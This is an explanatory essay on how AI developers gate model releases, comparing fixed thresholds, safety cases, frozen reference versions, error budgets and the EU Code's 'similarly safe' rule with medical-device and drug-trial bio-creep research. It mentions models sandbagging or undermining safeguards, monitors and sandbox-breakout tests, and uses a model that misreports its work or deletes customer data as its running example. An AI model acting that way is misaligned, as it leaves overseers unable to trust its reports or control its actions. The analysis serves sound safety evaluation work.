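Anthropic has relied less on sharp thresholds since it introduced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and includes a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), Anthropic had found that some models came close to a threshold, but it could not establish whether they had crossed it. In biology, its tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. TuttoTech also reports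 that some observers worry risk could rise gradually under the more flexible approach without ever setting off an alarm. Mowshowitz's second article on the policy, also titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes version 3.0 as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

Anthropic still uses thresholds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company announced it had met a threshold for AI-assisted research, which concerns a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Meeting a threshold that depends on a company's overall progress can be a reason to strengthen its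 protections, but it cannot settle whether a particular candidate model is fit for release.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", and the company uses a separate alert threshold to warn that a model is approaching one. According to Newman and colleagues, Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and that a revision within the next few months might reach the critical level. Google released the model and sped up its work on protections. The lower threshold gives the company time to prepare that a single threshold would not.

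The thresholds at all three companies mainly concern capability. OpenAI's rules for safeguards come closest to limiting conduct. For each safeguard, OpenAI chooses a measure of its effectiveness and a level it must reach. If the safeguard is the model's own refusal to help with weapons, that level in effect limits how often the model may comply. OpenAI also tracks whether models tend to deliberately underperform on tests or undermine their safeguards. If a model does, the framework calls for more cautious testing or sturdier safeguards, but it sets no maximum rate for the behaviour.

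Newman and colleagues describe thresholds that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have recommended for eight areas of risk. These areas include deception, toxicity and discrimination, which concern how a model behaves.

### Safety cases

A developer can also argue that a model is safe enough without relying on any one number. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have used such arguments for years, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain their decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced and said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

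For the coding agent, the main claim might be that the agent will permanently destroy a customer's data no more than once a year. Several narrower claims would support it: the model rarely tries to delete data without permission, restricted permissions block most attempts, monitors catch many of the rest, and backups let customers recover lost data. The developer needs evidence for each claim, such as test results for the model and simulated attacks on the permissions. Strong backups could make up for a mediocre monitor, so the decision does not depend on one score.

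The reviewer also has to consider whether the protections could fail together. If the monitor and the permissions each stop 90% of attempts independently, only 1% get past both, but if the model finds a way to defeat both at once, the combination may be no better than either one alone. OpenAI therefore tests how reliably its monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their sandboxes.

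A safety case can also account for greater use and new uses, such as always-on agents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for this by requiring OpenAI to record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold.

The disadvantage is that a team can adjust an argument more easily than a numerical threshold. After a bad test result, it can add a paragraph explaining why the result matters less than it seems. OpenAI has tried to make this harder in its guidelines for large training runs, published in September 2026. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. The run pauses automatically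 if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats a full safety case as an aspiration. The company doubts that it can yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but thinks that following them all would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He is also uneasy about relying on a list of risks, and a list offers no protection against a risk that nobody thought to include.

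### Are the numbers arbitrary?

Nothing important changes at exactly 5%, so it is fair to ask why a threshold should be 5% rather than 4% or 7%. A developer that picks a round number without giving a reason has not shown that a model below it is safe.

A non-regression gate has the same problem, because its margin is also a choice and the incumbent's score is whatever the last round of training produced. Deriving a threshold at least shows where the number came from and which assumptions matter most. In the data-loss example, tolerating two incidents a year instead of one doubles the permitted rate of attempts. But if the safeguards stop only 90% of attempts rather than 99%, the permitted rate falls tenfold, from 1 in 36,500 to 1 in 365,000. The estimate of the safeguards' effectiveness therefore matters more than the choice between one incident and two, and the developer can test it. Thresholds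 are harder to derive for behaviour such as flattery, where people disagree about what counts as harm.

Some fixed thresholds have no such derivation and are in effect comparisons with an earlier version. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate for a marketing assistant made up of several AI agents. A new version must complete at least 80% of its test tasks. Early versions had completed about 92% to 95%, and Maiorano set the threshold 12 to 15 points lower so that the team could keep adding features without constant false alarms. A new version may therefore fail up to 20% of tasks, whereas the early ones failed about 5% to 8%. A non-regression gate that compared new versions with those early ones and allowed a three-point margin would have limited failures to about 8% to 11%.

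Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the team expanded the test set from 59 scenarios to 133, and success rates fell as the tests became harder. The 80% threshold was loose enough that this drop didn't cause a false alarm. The gate as a whole, which also covers safety, speed and source citation, caught two builds that were failing badly at citation.

Unlike the 80% threshold, Maiorano's limit on response time is based on what users will tolerate. In internal trials, users gave up when an answer took more than 15 seconds, so the gate requires 95% of answers to arrive within that time, regardless of how fast earlier versions were. The 80% threshold can detect that the assistant has broken down, but Maiorano offers no evidence that users would accept an assistant that fails one task in five.

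## The case for combining the two

A comparison with the latest version can be precise, but its limit loosens each time a slightly worse model passes. A fixed threshold doesn't loosen, but a developer that uses it alone can replace a good model with a worse one. The simplest combination applies both rules and takes whichever limit is stricter:

$$\text{release if } \; p_{\text{new}} \le \min(p_{\text{old}} + m,\; T)$$

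Other designs keep the comparison but change the baseline, so that one poor release cannot loosen the limit for the next.

### A reference version that stays the same

A developer can keep one earlier model unchanged, as a *reference version*, and compare every candidate with it:

$$\text{release if } \; p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{ref}} + M$$

Here *M* is the total loss the developer will accept, however many releases separate the candidate from the reference. The developer first assesses the reference thoroughly, including whether it is good enough in absolute terms. It then saves the reference model and its settings, and runs that model beside each candidate on the same prompts with the same grader. Rerunning the reference keeps the advantages of a paired comparison, which would be lost with a score saved from a year ago because the prompts or the grader may have changed since. The developer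 also has to keep the old model working.

China's medical-device regulator, the NMPA, uses a reference of this kind. As *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains, a manufacturer that retrains its software on new data compares the result with the last registered version. If the difference in performance is statistically significant, the manufacturer must submit the update for review, and otherwise it can manage the update itself. A series of small updates therefore cannot move the point of comparison. But the rule shares a weakness with the no-detected-harm rule, because a manufacturer that tests on few patients is less likely to find a significant difference.

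A frozen reference becomes less useful as models improve. Suppose the reference misreports in 12% of tasks, the incumbent in 2%, and *M* is one percentage point. A candidate could misreport six times as often as the incumbent and still pass. To prevent this, the developer can replace the reference whenever it has shown that another version is better.

### Every earlier version, or a total budget for losses

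A stricter gate compares the candidate with every version the developer has approved. For a single failure rate, this amounts to comparing it with the best of them:

$$\text{release if } \; p_{\text{new}} \le \min(p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_k) + m$$

A better release tightens this limit, and a worse one leaves it where it was.

A developer can also set a budget for losses, adding up the rise in the failure rate at each release and stopping when the total reaches a limit *B*. If the developer subtracts improvements from the total, it equals the difference in failure rate between the newest version and the first, so the budget is the same as a frozen-reference gate with *M* = *B*. If improvements are not subtracted, the budget is stricter, because later improvements cannot offset earlier losses.

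Suppose a developer has approved three successive versions of a model, which misreport in 5%, 3% and 3.8% of tasks. The margin for each comparison with the previous version is one percentage point. The loss budget is two points in total, and improvements don't offset losses, so the increase from 3% to 3.8% uses 0.8 points of it.

| Rule | Limit for the next candidate | Candidate at 4.5% | Candidate at 5.5% |
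|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 4.8% | Release | Hold back |
| Frozen first version | 6% | Release | Release |
| Every earlier version | 4% | Hold back | Hold back |
| Loss budget | 5% | Release | Hold back |

A comparison with every earlier version is harder to pass when the developer measures several kinds of behaviour. One earlier version may have misreported the least, and another may have deleted the fewest files. A candidate then has to come close to both results, even though no single version achieved the two together.

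A new version can also lose abilities that earlier versions had. *The Frontier Must Grow* describes experiments with a gate that promoted every candidate with a net gain on a development set and that ended up rejecting none. The gate included 300 items for detecting forgetting but did not test whether a new model kept the gains from each earlier round. In the third round of training, the new models got wrong 14% to 30% of the exam items their predecessors had answered correctly, even though their total scores rose. Retraining on identical data with a different random seed also changed which items a model got right, so much of this turnover was noise. Rejecting every model that got any such item wrong would have ruled out improved models, whereas a limit on the drop in total score would allow some turnover.

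### Six policies for updating medical software

Regulators of medical AI face what *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* calls "the update problem". If they approve only software that never changes, patients miss out on later improvements, but letting approved software change may introduce new risks. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed that manufacturers describe in advance the changes they expect to make and a procedure for approving them, but it did not specify the procedure.

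Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several approval procedures. The software in their study decides whether a patient has a condition. Its *sensitivity* is the share of ill patients it detects, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if it is no more than 0.05 worse on either measure and better on at least one. The manufacturer may propose any update, including a harmful one.

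| Policy | Rule for approving an update |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Never update |
| Blind | Approve everything |
| Reset | Test against the latest approved version |
| Baseline | Test against the first version |
| BAC | Test against every approved version, with a limit on the expected number of bad approvals |
| BABR | Test against approved versions, with a limit on bad approvals relative to proven improvements |

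Reset is a non-regression gate that also requires improvement in at least one respect, and Baseline uses a frozen reference. Both allow a 5% chance of error in each test.

BAC stands for "bad approval count". An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it, so a slow decline counts as an error even if each step looked harmless. In the simulations, BAC kept the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Each new candidate uses part of this error budget, which BAC recovers once the candidate's tests have left the window. If BAC divided the budget evenly among 15 candidates, each could have about a 1.3% chance of wrongful approval.

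For each candidate, BAC runs the comparisons from the oldest approved version to the newest and stops at the first failure. This lets it use the candidate's full error allowance in every comparison. A bad candidate can pass only by wrongly passing the first comparison it should fail, so later comparisons do not add to the risk.

BABR, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", also rewards progress by increasing the error budget when the manufacturer proves that an approved version is superior to the current benchmark. That version then becomes the new benchmark. Approval alone does not increase the budget, since otherwise a manufacturer could build it up by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

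### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. In one, the proposals slowly worsened over 200 time steps. Each proposal was 0.025 worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 0.0125 better on the other, alternating between the two, so two such steps lowered both by 0.0125. In another simulation, lasting 100 steps, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternately worsened and improved for ten steps at a time. The table gives the average specificity and sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

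| Policy | Slowly worsening proposals | Rising and falling proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.787 / 0.788 | 0.697 / 0.697 |
| Reset | 0.719 / 0.715 | 0.801 / 0.801 |
| Baseline | 0.778 / 0.779 | 0.749 / 0.749 |
| BAC | 0.781 / 0.778 | 0.799 / 0.799 |
| BABR | 0.782 / 0.777 | 0.799 / 0.799 |

When the proposed updates slowly got worse, Reset approved about nine of them on average and lost about seven percentage points on each measure. BAC and BABR each approved about one update and lost about one point or less. Baseline did almost as well as BAC and BABR because the first version was the best and so made a good reference.

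When the quality of proposals rose and fell, Baseline did badly because it compared them with the first version, a frozen reference that became less useful over time. The first version scored only about 0.70, so a model at 0.75 passed easily even if the version in use had reached 0.80. Baseline approved about 42 updates, many of them worse than earlier ones. Reset approved fewer than three and finished slightly ahead of BAC and BABR.

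Reset therefore does not always lead to creep. It failed when each proposal lost more on one measure than it gained on the other. It did well when performance rose and fell, probably because it requires each new version to improve on at least one measure, which rules out versions that are worse on both. An ordinary non-regression gate does not require any improvement, so it would let through more models that perform worse.

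### The price of an error budget

BAC and BABR are slower to approve good updates because they require stronger evidence. Feng and colleagues measured the effect of this delay by averaging performance over the whole run, so a policy that approves an improvement late gets a lower score.

In one of these simulations, the manufacturer retrained the same kind of model on a growing set of data. Every policy that allowed updates ended with both measures between 0.95 and 0.96, but specificity over the whole run averaged 0.858 under BAC, 0.879 under Reset and 0.928 under Blind. In a shorter simulation with large improvements, the updating policies all ended at about 0.80. Average specificity was 0.753 for BAC, 0.757 for BABR, 0.770 for Reset and 0.790 for Blind.

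Compared with Reset, the error budget lowered average performance by one to two percentage points when the proposals were good, but raised final performance by about six points when they were slowly getting worse. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often a manufacturer proposes worse versions and how much harm a decline would do before anyone noticed it.

The budget gave much less protection when conditions changed. Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that were worse than the current version on average but looked better at certain times. Under BAC, specificity ended at 0.632, compared with 0.772 for never updating. They recommend checking that the ranking of versions stays reasonably constant before using either policy. An AI developer whose customers keep finding new uses for its models would struggle to meet that condition.

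If BAC never recovered the error budget it used, each new candidate would have to pass with a smaller allowance than the last, until almost none could pass. *The Frontier Must Grow* recorded error allowances of 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042 for its three rounds. These figures match the formula 0.05 / (*k*(*k* + 1)) for round *k*, which keeps the total from ever exceeding 0.05. By the tenth round the allowance would be about 0.0005. The experiments did not enforce these allowances, and three of the twelve candidates that the gate accepted would have failed under them.

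BAC avoids this by recovering its budget, so it limits bad approvals within each window but not over the software's lifetime. Feng and colleagues suggest that people who want both lasting protection and quick updates may need something other than full automation. Experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, and an automatic policy could handle the updates in between.

### A ceiling first, a comparison second

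None of the comparisons can show that the first version was acceptable. One remedy is to apply a fixed limit on harm before making any comparison. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) describes a control system for generative AI that does this. Before a release, the developer sets a maximum risk for each of six areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and violence. A model is eligible only if its measured risk is within the limit in every area, no blocking problem remains open, and monitoring and rollback are ready. Low risk in one area cannot make up for exceeding the limit in another.

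The release check in SAGE does not rank candidates, but the running system does rank possible responses to a request. It first rules out every response whose estimated risk exceeds the ceiling, then picks from the rest the one with the least needless refusal, intrusion on privacy, review work and delay. A developer could choose between release candidates in the same order, first rejecting those above the ceiling and then comparing the others with a reference version.

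The order matters because a single combined score allows usefulness to offset harm. In Eslamimehr's test of commercial models, for example, the overall score combined four measures, with 45% of the weight on the safe handling of harmful requests. GPT-5.5 complied with harmful requests slightly more than GPT-5 mini did, scoring 0.033 against 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. But GPT-5.5 had the better overall score, 0.93 against 0.87, because it was more helpful with harmless requests and better at redirecting harmful ones. A developer with a ceiling of 0.03 for harmful compliance would have rejected GPT-5.5 before looking at its helpfulness. Each model's scores come from only a few dozen judged answers, so the difference in harmful compliance may be due to chance.

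Under SAGE, if no option meets the ceiling, the system picks the least risky one and leaves the ceiling unchanged. A developer that has to keep a model running could apply the same rule when both the incumbent and a better candidate miss the ceiling. It would release the candidate and hold the next one to the same ceiling. However, a developer could invoke this exception at every release and never meet the ceiling. Setting a deadline after which the developer has to restrict the service would reduce that danger.

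So far SAGE is mostly a design. Eslamimehr implemented the model tests and formally checked simplified versions of the control rules, but the signing, review and rollback services exist only as specifications.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* already contains a rule that combines a judgement of acceptable risk with a comparison. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the chapter, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act.

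A company that signs up to the chapter must define measurable levels of risk, leave a safety margin, and proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them first, and if necessary restrict or withdraw the model. But it can skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model.

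A model can normally serve as a reference only if it has completed the full risk assessment, its risks were found acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report. The company must also know the model's design and behaviour well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Models that were on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through the assessment. The French rules for trams are stricter about old systems, since they require a record of safe service.

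Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for the new model:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight tests of capability, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference, for example in design or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

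These conditions exclude many new flagship models. A model that is much better than its predecessor at finding security flaws will probably fail the second condition for cyberattacks, though it might still qualify for another risk. The provision is more useful for a cheaper model or a minor update.

For a risk on which the model qualifies, the company does not have to have independent outside evaluators test the model before release or give such evaluators free access to it afterwards. It also does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies on every risk the company has identified, the company does not have to update that report every six months. It still has to identify the risks and explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a hypothetical company applying the provision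 runs lighter tests to confirm that the model stays within established bounds, but still watches for unexpected behaviour and fully assesses every risk on which the model does not qualify.

The chapter leaves open whether a company can chain such claims. Suppose model A goes through the full assessment and model B qualifies by comparison with A. If model C could then qualify by comparison with B, the reference model would change with each release, and a series of negligible differences could add up to a material one.

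The chapter doesn't mention such chains, but its rules for a failed reference suggest that B cannot serve as a reference for C. If A loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference for B or complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of B's full assessment. That wording implies that B never completed the full assessment, as a reference must. On this reading, C has to be compared with A, which makes A a frozen reference. A company could argue that B did complete the assessment because it went through every part that applied to it, but this reading is less natural. The AI Office could settle the question by stating explicitly that B cannot serve as a reference.

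The six-month period is long by the standards of 2026. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra in less than three months, so the case for a model's safety could fail and the company could still sell the model for its whole time as the flagship. However, the chapter separately requires the company to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to think its justification no longer holds.

### Periodic full review

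All these designs depend on tests and references that become outdated, so a developer also needs to conduct a full review of the model from time to time. In that review, the developer can add new tests, examine what went wrong in use, compare the current version with the original and latest references, and check whether the ceiling is still low enough.

The review is also the natural time to choose a new reference, but if the latest version automatically became the reference each time, the limit would creep up again, though more slowly. If *M* were one percentage point, the limit could rise by a point at every review. A developer can avoid this by adopting a new reference only if it is better than the old one, or by keeping a ceiling on the limit that doesn't rise when the reference changes.

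A review every couple of years, as Feng and colleagues suggest for medical software, would be too rare for a fast-moving AI developer. OpenAI released three versions in its Sol line in about two months in the autumn of 2026, and a developer keeping that pace would release about 36 versions between reviews. The EU Code requires companies to reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year, and SAGE gives every approval an expiry date.

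A developer can also tie reviews to events. Under the EU Code, a developer may have to repeat the full risk assessment and update its report after a serious incident or a material change in a model's abilities or use. If the developer deliberately makes a change that requires such an update, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

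## Whether small permitted losses add up

Small permitted losses can add up, depending on whether new versions tend to be worse than the ones they replace and on how the developer handles uncertain test results. Medical regulators have used comparison rules for decades. Drug trials show little sign of a decline on average, but a dangerous hip implant reached the market through a chain of comparisons.

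### Ten releases at half a point each

Let *p*₀ be the first version's failure rate and *m* the margin. The gate allows the next version a failure rate of up to *p*₀ + *m*. If that version uses the whole margin, its successor may go up to *p*₀ + 2*m*, and after *n* releases the limit is

$$p_n \le p_0 + n\,m$$

Suppose a model misreports its work in 2% of tasks and the margin is 0.5 percentage points. After ten releases, the gate would permit a rate of 7%. At a million tasks a day, false reports could rise from 20,000 to 70,000 a day. A developer that kept up the pace of OpenAI's Sol line in the autumn of 2026 would reach its tenth release in about seven months and its 36th in two years, when the limit would be 20%.

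A margin written as a ratio compounds, so the limit rises faster. Half a point is a quarter of the initial 2% rate. If the developer instead allowed each version to misreport up to a quarter more often than the one before, the limit would reach 18.6% after ten releases. Margins in cardiology trials can compound in the same way. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of such trials, found that studies comparing stents or heart valves from different manufacturers often used relative margins above 1.5. A margin of 1.5 allows the new device to have 50% more bad outcomes than the old one. If three successive generations each used up that margin, the third would have 3.4 times the original rate.

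### Why no single release reveals the decline

A developer with perfect tests would still release all ten versions, because each rise is within the margin. With ordinary tests, it may not see a rise at all. The number of test prompts needed to tell two failure rates apart, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is approximately

$$N = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

for each version, if the two versions answer separate prompts. The value of *z*<sub>α</sub> sets the risk of a false alarm, and is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% level. The value of *z*<sub>β</sub> sets the chance of detecting a real difference, known as the test's power, and is 0.842 for 80%. Their sum squared is about 6.18. For a rise from 2% to 2.5%,

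$$N = \frac{6.18 \times (0.0196 + 0.0244)}{0.005^2} \approx 11{,}000$$

and for a rise from 2% to 7%,

$$N = \frac{6.18 \times (0.0196 + 0.0651)}{0.05^2} \approx 210$$

The table gives the prompts needed per version at several points in the series.

| Release | Permitted rate | Prompts to detect the rise since the previous version | Prompts to detect the rise since the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
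| 1st | 2.5% | 10,900 | 10,900 |
| 2nd | 3% | 13,200 | 3,000 |
| 5th | 4.5% | 20,100 | 620 |
| 10th | 7% | 31,100 | 210 |

As the decline continues, it becomes easier to detect by comparing a new model with the first version but harder to detect by comparing it with the latest one, because results vary more from prompt to prompt at higher failure rates. A developer that has deleted its first version can make only the harder comparison.

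With 1,000 prompts per version, the standard error of the first comparison is 0.66 points, which is larger than the half-point rise. The test would find a statistically significant rise only about 19% of the time, and the worse version would get the better score more than a fifth of the time. A test of the same size would almost certainly detect a rise from 2% to 7%. Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number needed. If their results are correlated at 0.78, as in the earlier worked example, the first comparison needs about 2,400 prompts instead of 11,000. However, more precise tests cannot prevent a decline that the margin permits.

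### What to do with an uncertain result

Instead of using the lenient no-detected-harm rule or the strict non-inferiority test, a developer can ignore the uncertainty and release the candidate whenever the measured loss (the *point estimate*) is within the margin.

Zhang and colleagues tested all three rules in a simulation where the candidate got worse on one slice and improved on all the others. Each slice had 512 examples and a permitted loss of 0.020, and the candidate's true loss on the bad slice was 0.022. The table shows how often each rule released this candidate.

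| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-detected-harm rule got worse as the number of slices grew. With 32 slices, a few are likely to look harmed by chance. The usual statistical correction for this raises the amount of evidence needed to flag harm on each slice, so real harm is easier to miss. The non-inferiority test did not have this problem, because the candidate had to pass on every slice and the one bad slice was enough to block it.

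The strict test also blocked good candidates. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that had improved by 0.01 on every slice, the non-inferiority test released it 96% of the time with one slice but only 24% with 32. Quadrupling the data to 2,048 examples per slice raised the release rate to 100% in both cases.

The strict gate released no update in ten runs of their handwritten-digit experiment, which had only 35 to 37 test examples for each digit. With so few examples, their version of the test required measured accuracy to rise by about 38 percentage points on every digit, which is impossible for a classifier that is already more than 90% accurate. They calculated that it would take about 6,700 examples per digit to shrink the uncertainty to the size of the three-point margin. A less conservative test would need fewer examples.

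Starting from the model that misreports in 2% of tasks, a developer would reach the 7% limit after ten releases in a row, each half a point worse than the last. A candidate that is worse by exactly this margin passes the no-detected-harm rule about 95% of the time, the point-estimate rule 50% and the non-inferiority test 5%. To release ten such versions, the developer would therefore have to test about 11 candidates under the first rule, 20 under the second and 200 under the third.

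Under the no-detected-harm rule, the total can exceed 7%. With 1,000 prompts per version, a candidate that misreports in 3% of tasks, one percentage point more than the incumbent, would pass about 82% of the time. The limit of *n* times *m* therefore holds only if the developer's tests can catch losses larger than the margin.

A developer's wording can leave open which rule it has applied. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on requests that combine text and images, and adds that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". This could mean that the model did not get worse, or that the test was too small to show that it did. Suppose the share of safe answers had dropped by two points with a standard error of 1.5. The drop would not be statistically significant, but the data would be consistent with a true drop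 of as much as 4.5 points. A developer can settle the matter by publishing the confidence interval for the difference and the largest loss it would have accepted. OpenAI gives confidence intervals for its jailbreak tests in the same document.

### When the losses accumulate

The worst case assumes that every version is worse than its predecessor by the full margin. In practice, some versions are better and some are worse, so if the changes average zero, they partly cancel. With a typical change of 0.5 points (one standard deviation), the total change after ten releases without a gate would typically be about 1.6 points in either direction, rather than five points upwards. A gate blocks some of the worst candidates, so the versions that get through improve slightly on average.

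Steady pressure in one direction is more dangerous. Suppose customers give higher ratings to a model that reports success, whether or not it succeeded, and the developer trains each new version on those ratings. Every round of training then pushes misreporting up. A developer can also create this pressure deliberately by accepting a little more misreporting in each version in exchange for a faster or cheaper model.

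The table compares the three rules using a simple model. Each candidate's true change in the misreporting rate varies around an average with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the margin is 0.5 points, and the developer tests each version on 1,000 separate prompts. Each cell gives the share of candidates released and the average change among those released, in percentage points.

| Candidates on average | No detected harm | Point estimate | Non-inferiority |
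|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points better | 99%, −0.31 | 83%, −0.39 | 36%, −0.61 |
| Unchanged | 97%, −0.02 | 73%, −0.14 | 24%, −0.39 |
| 0.3 points worse | 94%, +0.26 | 60%, +0.10 | 14%, −0.18 |

When candidates tend to be worse, ten releases under the no-detected-harm rule raise the misreporting rate from 2% to about 4.6%. The rate reaches about 3% under the point-estimate rule. It falls under the non-inferiority test, but the developer has to discard six out of seven candidates. The margin is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the developer treats uncertainty.

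The non-inferiority test protects against losses partly because data is limited. With only 1,000 prompts, a candidate has to score about 0.6 points better than the incumbent to show that it is no more than 0.5 points worse. With unlimited data, all three rules would release exactly those candidates whose true loss is within the margin, and the average change under the same pressure would be close to zero. Under stronger pressure, even the non-inferiority test would allow losses on average. If candidates were 0.8 points worse on average, about one in 20 would pass, and those would be 0.17 points worse on average.

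Large improvements can offset the small losses. Suppose each major training run halves the misreporting rate, and four smaller updates between major runs each add half a percentage point. A rate that starts at 2% climbs to 4%, falls back to 2% and climbs again, never exceeding 4%. Improvements of this size do occur. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But without the small losses, the rate in the example would be 1% after one major run and 0.5% after two, rather than 2% each time.

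Creep therefore happens only when the comparison version changes with each release, candidates tend to be slightly worse than the version they replace, and each loss is small enough to pass the developer's tests. If the comparison version stays fixed, the total loss can't exceed one margin, apart from testing errors. A moving comparison does little harm if candidates improve on average or vary without a trend. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, for example, the Reset policy failed when proposals slowly worsened but not when their quality rose and fell.

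### Drug trials

Once an effective drug exists for a serious disease, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so researchers test a new drug against the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, the new drug can be approved even if it is slightly less effective, which may be acceptable if it is easier to take or has fewer side effects. If each new drug then becomes the comparison for the next, these small losses could add up until a drug that does nothing is approved.

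Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated this process to find out how often it would happen. Each chain began with a trial of one drug against a placebo, followed by ten trials that each compared a new drug with an approved one. Patients on the placebo suffered the event the drugs were meant to prevent, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the first drug. Each of the ten later trials had to show that the new drug kept at least half the effect of the drug it was compared with. If each new drug kept only half the effect of the one before it, the tenth would have less than a thousandth of the first drug's effect.

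In the simulations, the standard drug's effect hardly declined. In one setting, where new drugs were on average somewhat weaker than the first, the standard's median effect after all 11 trials was 1.5. The standard's effect tended to rise and fall along a chain. Drugs with little or no effect (a ratio of 1.10 or less) were approved in only 0.6% of the chains. Even when the new drugs were much weaker, this happened in at most 6% of chains, and larger trials reduced that to 1%.

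One reason is that an approved drug replaced the current standard only if its estimated effect was larger. An ordinary non-regression gate lacks this protection. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also tried comparing new drugs with whichever approved drug would make it easiest for a useless one to pass, but this made little difference.

The statistical method probably mattered more. When the researchers estimated how a new drug compared with a placebo, they added the uncertainty of the new trial to that of all the earlier comparisons in the chain. The effect of a drug late in the chain was therefore very uncertain, which made it harder for the next drug to pass a trial against it. The test could be demanding even at the second link. In one real example, a lung cancer drug tested against an older one would have had to look about 1% better to prove that it kept half the older drug's effect. When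 the simulations ignored the uncertainty about the comparison drug, ineffective drugs were approved in as many as 48% of chains. An AI developer that compares each candidate only with the incumbent likewise ignores any uncertainty about how the incumbent compares with the first version.

Creep became more common when the drugs' effects changed from one trial to the next. In one set of simulations, the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs fell steadily from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. Ineffective drugs were then approved in up to 16.3% of chains, and larger trials helped less than before, reducing the figure only to 10.2%. When few patients can benefit from any of the drugs, a useless drug and a good one produce similar results, so the useless one looks non-inferior. The analysis still assumes that the older drug has the effect it had in earlier trials.

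AI developers can run into a similar problem when a test becomes too easy. If two versions both score nearly 100% on old prompts, their scores differ very little, even if the newer version is much worse at the tasks customers now give it.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson found the largest effect when they simulated companies that always aimed slightly below the current standard. This could happen if companies kept modifying a drug to reduce its side effects and lost a little effectiveness each time. When the share of responsive patients was also falling, ineffective drugs won approval in 23% of chains. When the new drugs instead clustered around a fixed level slightly below the first drug, the figure was zero.

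Mistakes in running a trial can also make a worse drug look equivalent. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* explains that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, and researchers still analyse them in their original groups, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Switching makes the two groups more alike, much as adding easy prompts shrinks the measured difference between two AI models.

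Studies of real trials are more reassuring than the worst case. In *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) looked for every registered non-inferiority trial of treatment effectiveness carried out from 2000 to 2007. They obtained results for 63 of the 74 completed trials that met their criteria. On average, the new treatments were slightly better than the old ones. The researchers had not expected this, and concluded that creep "is not imminent, at least on average".

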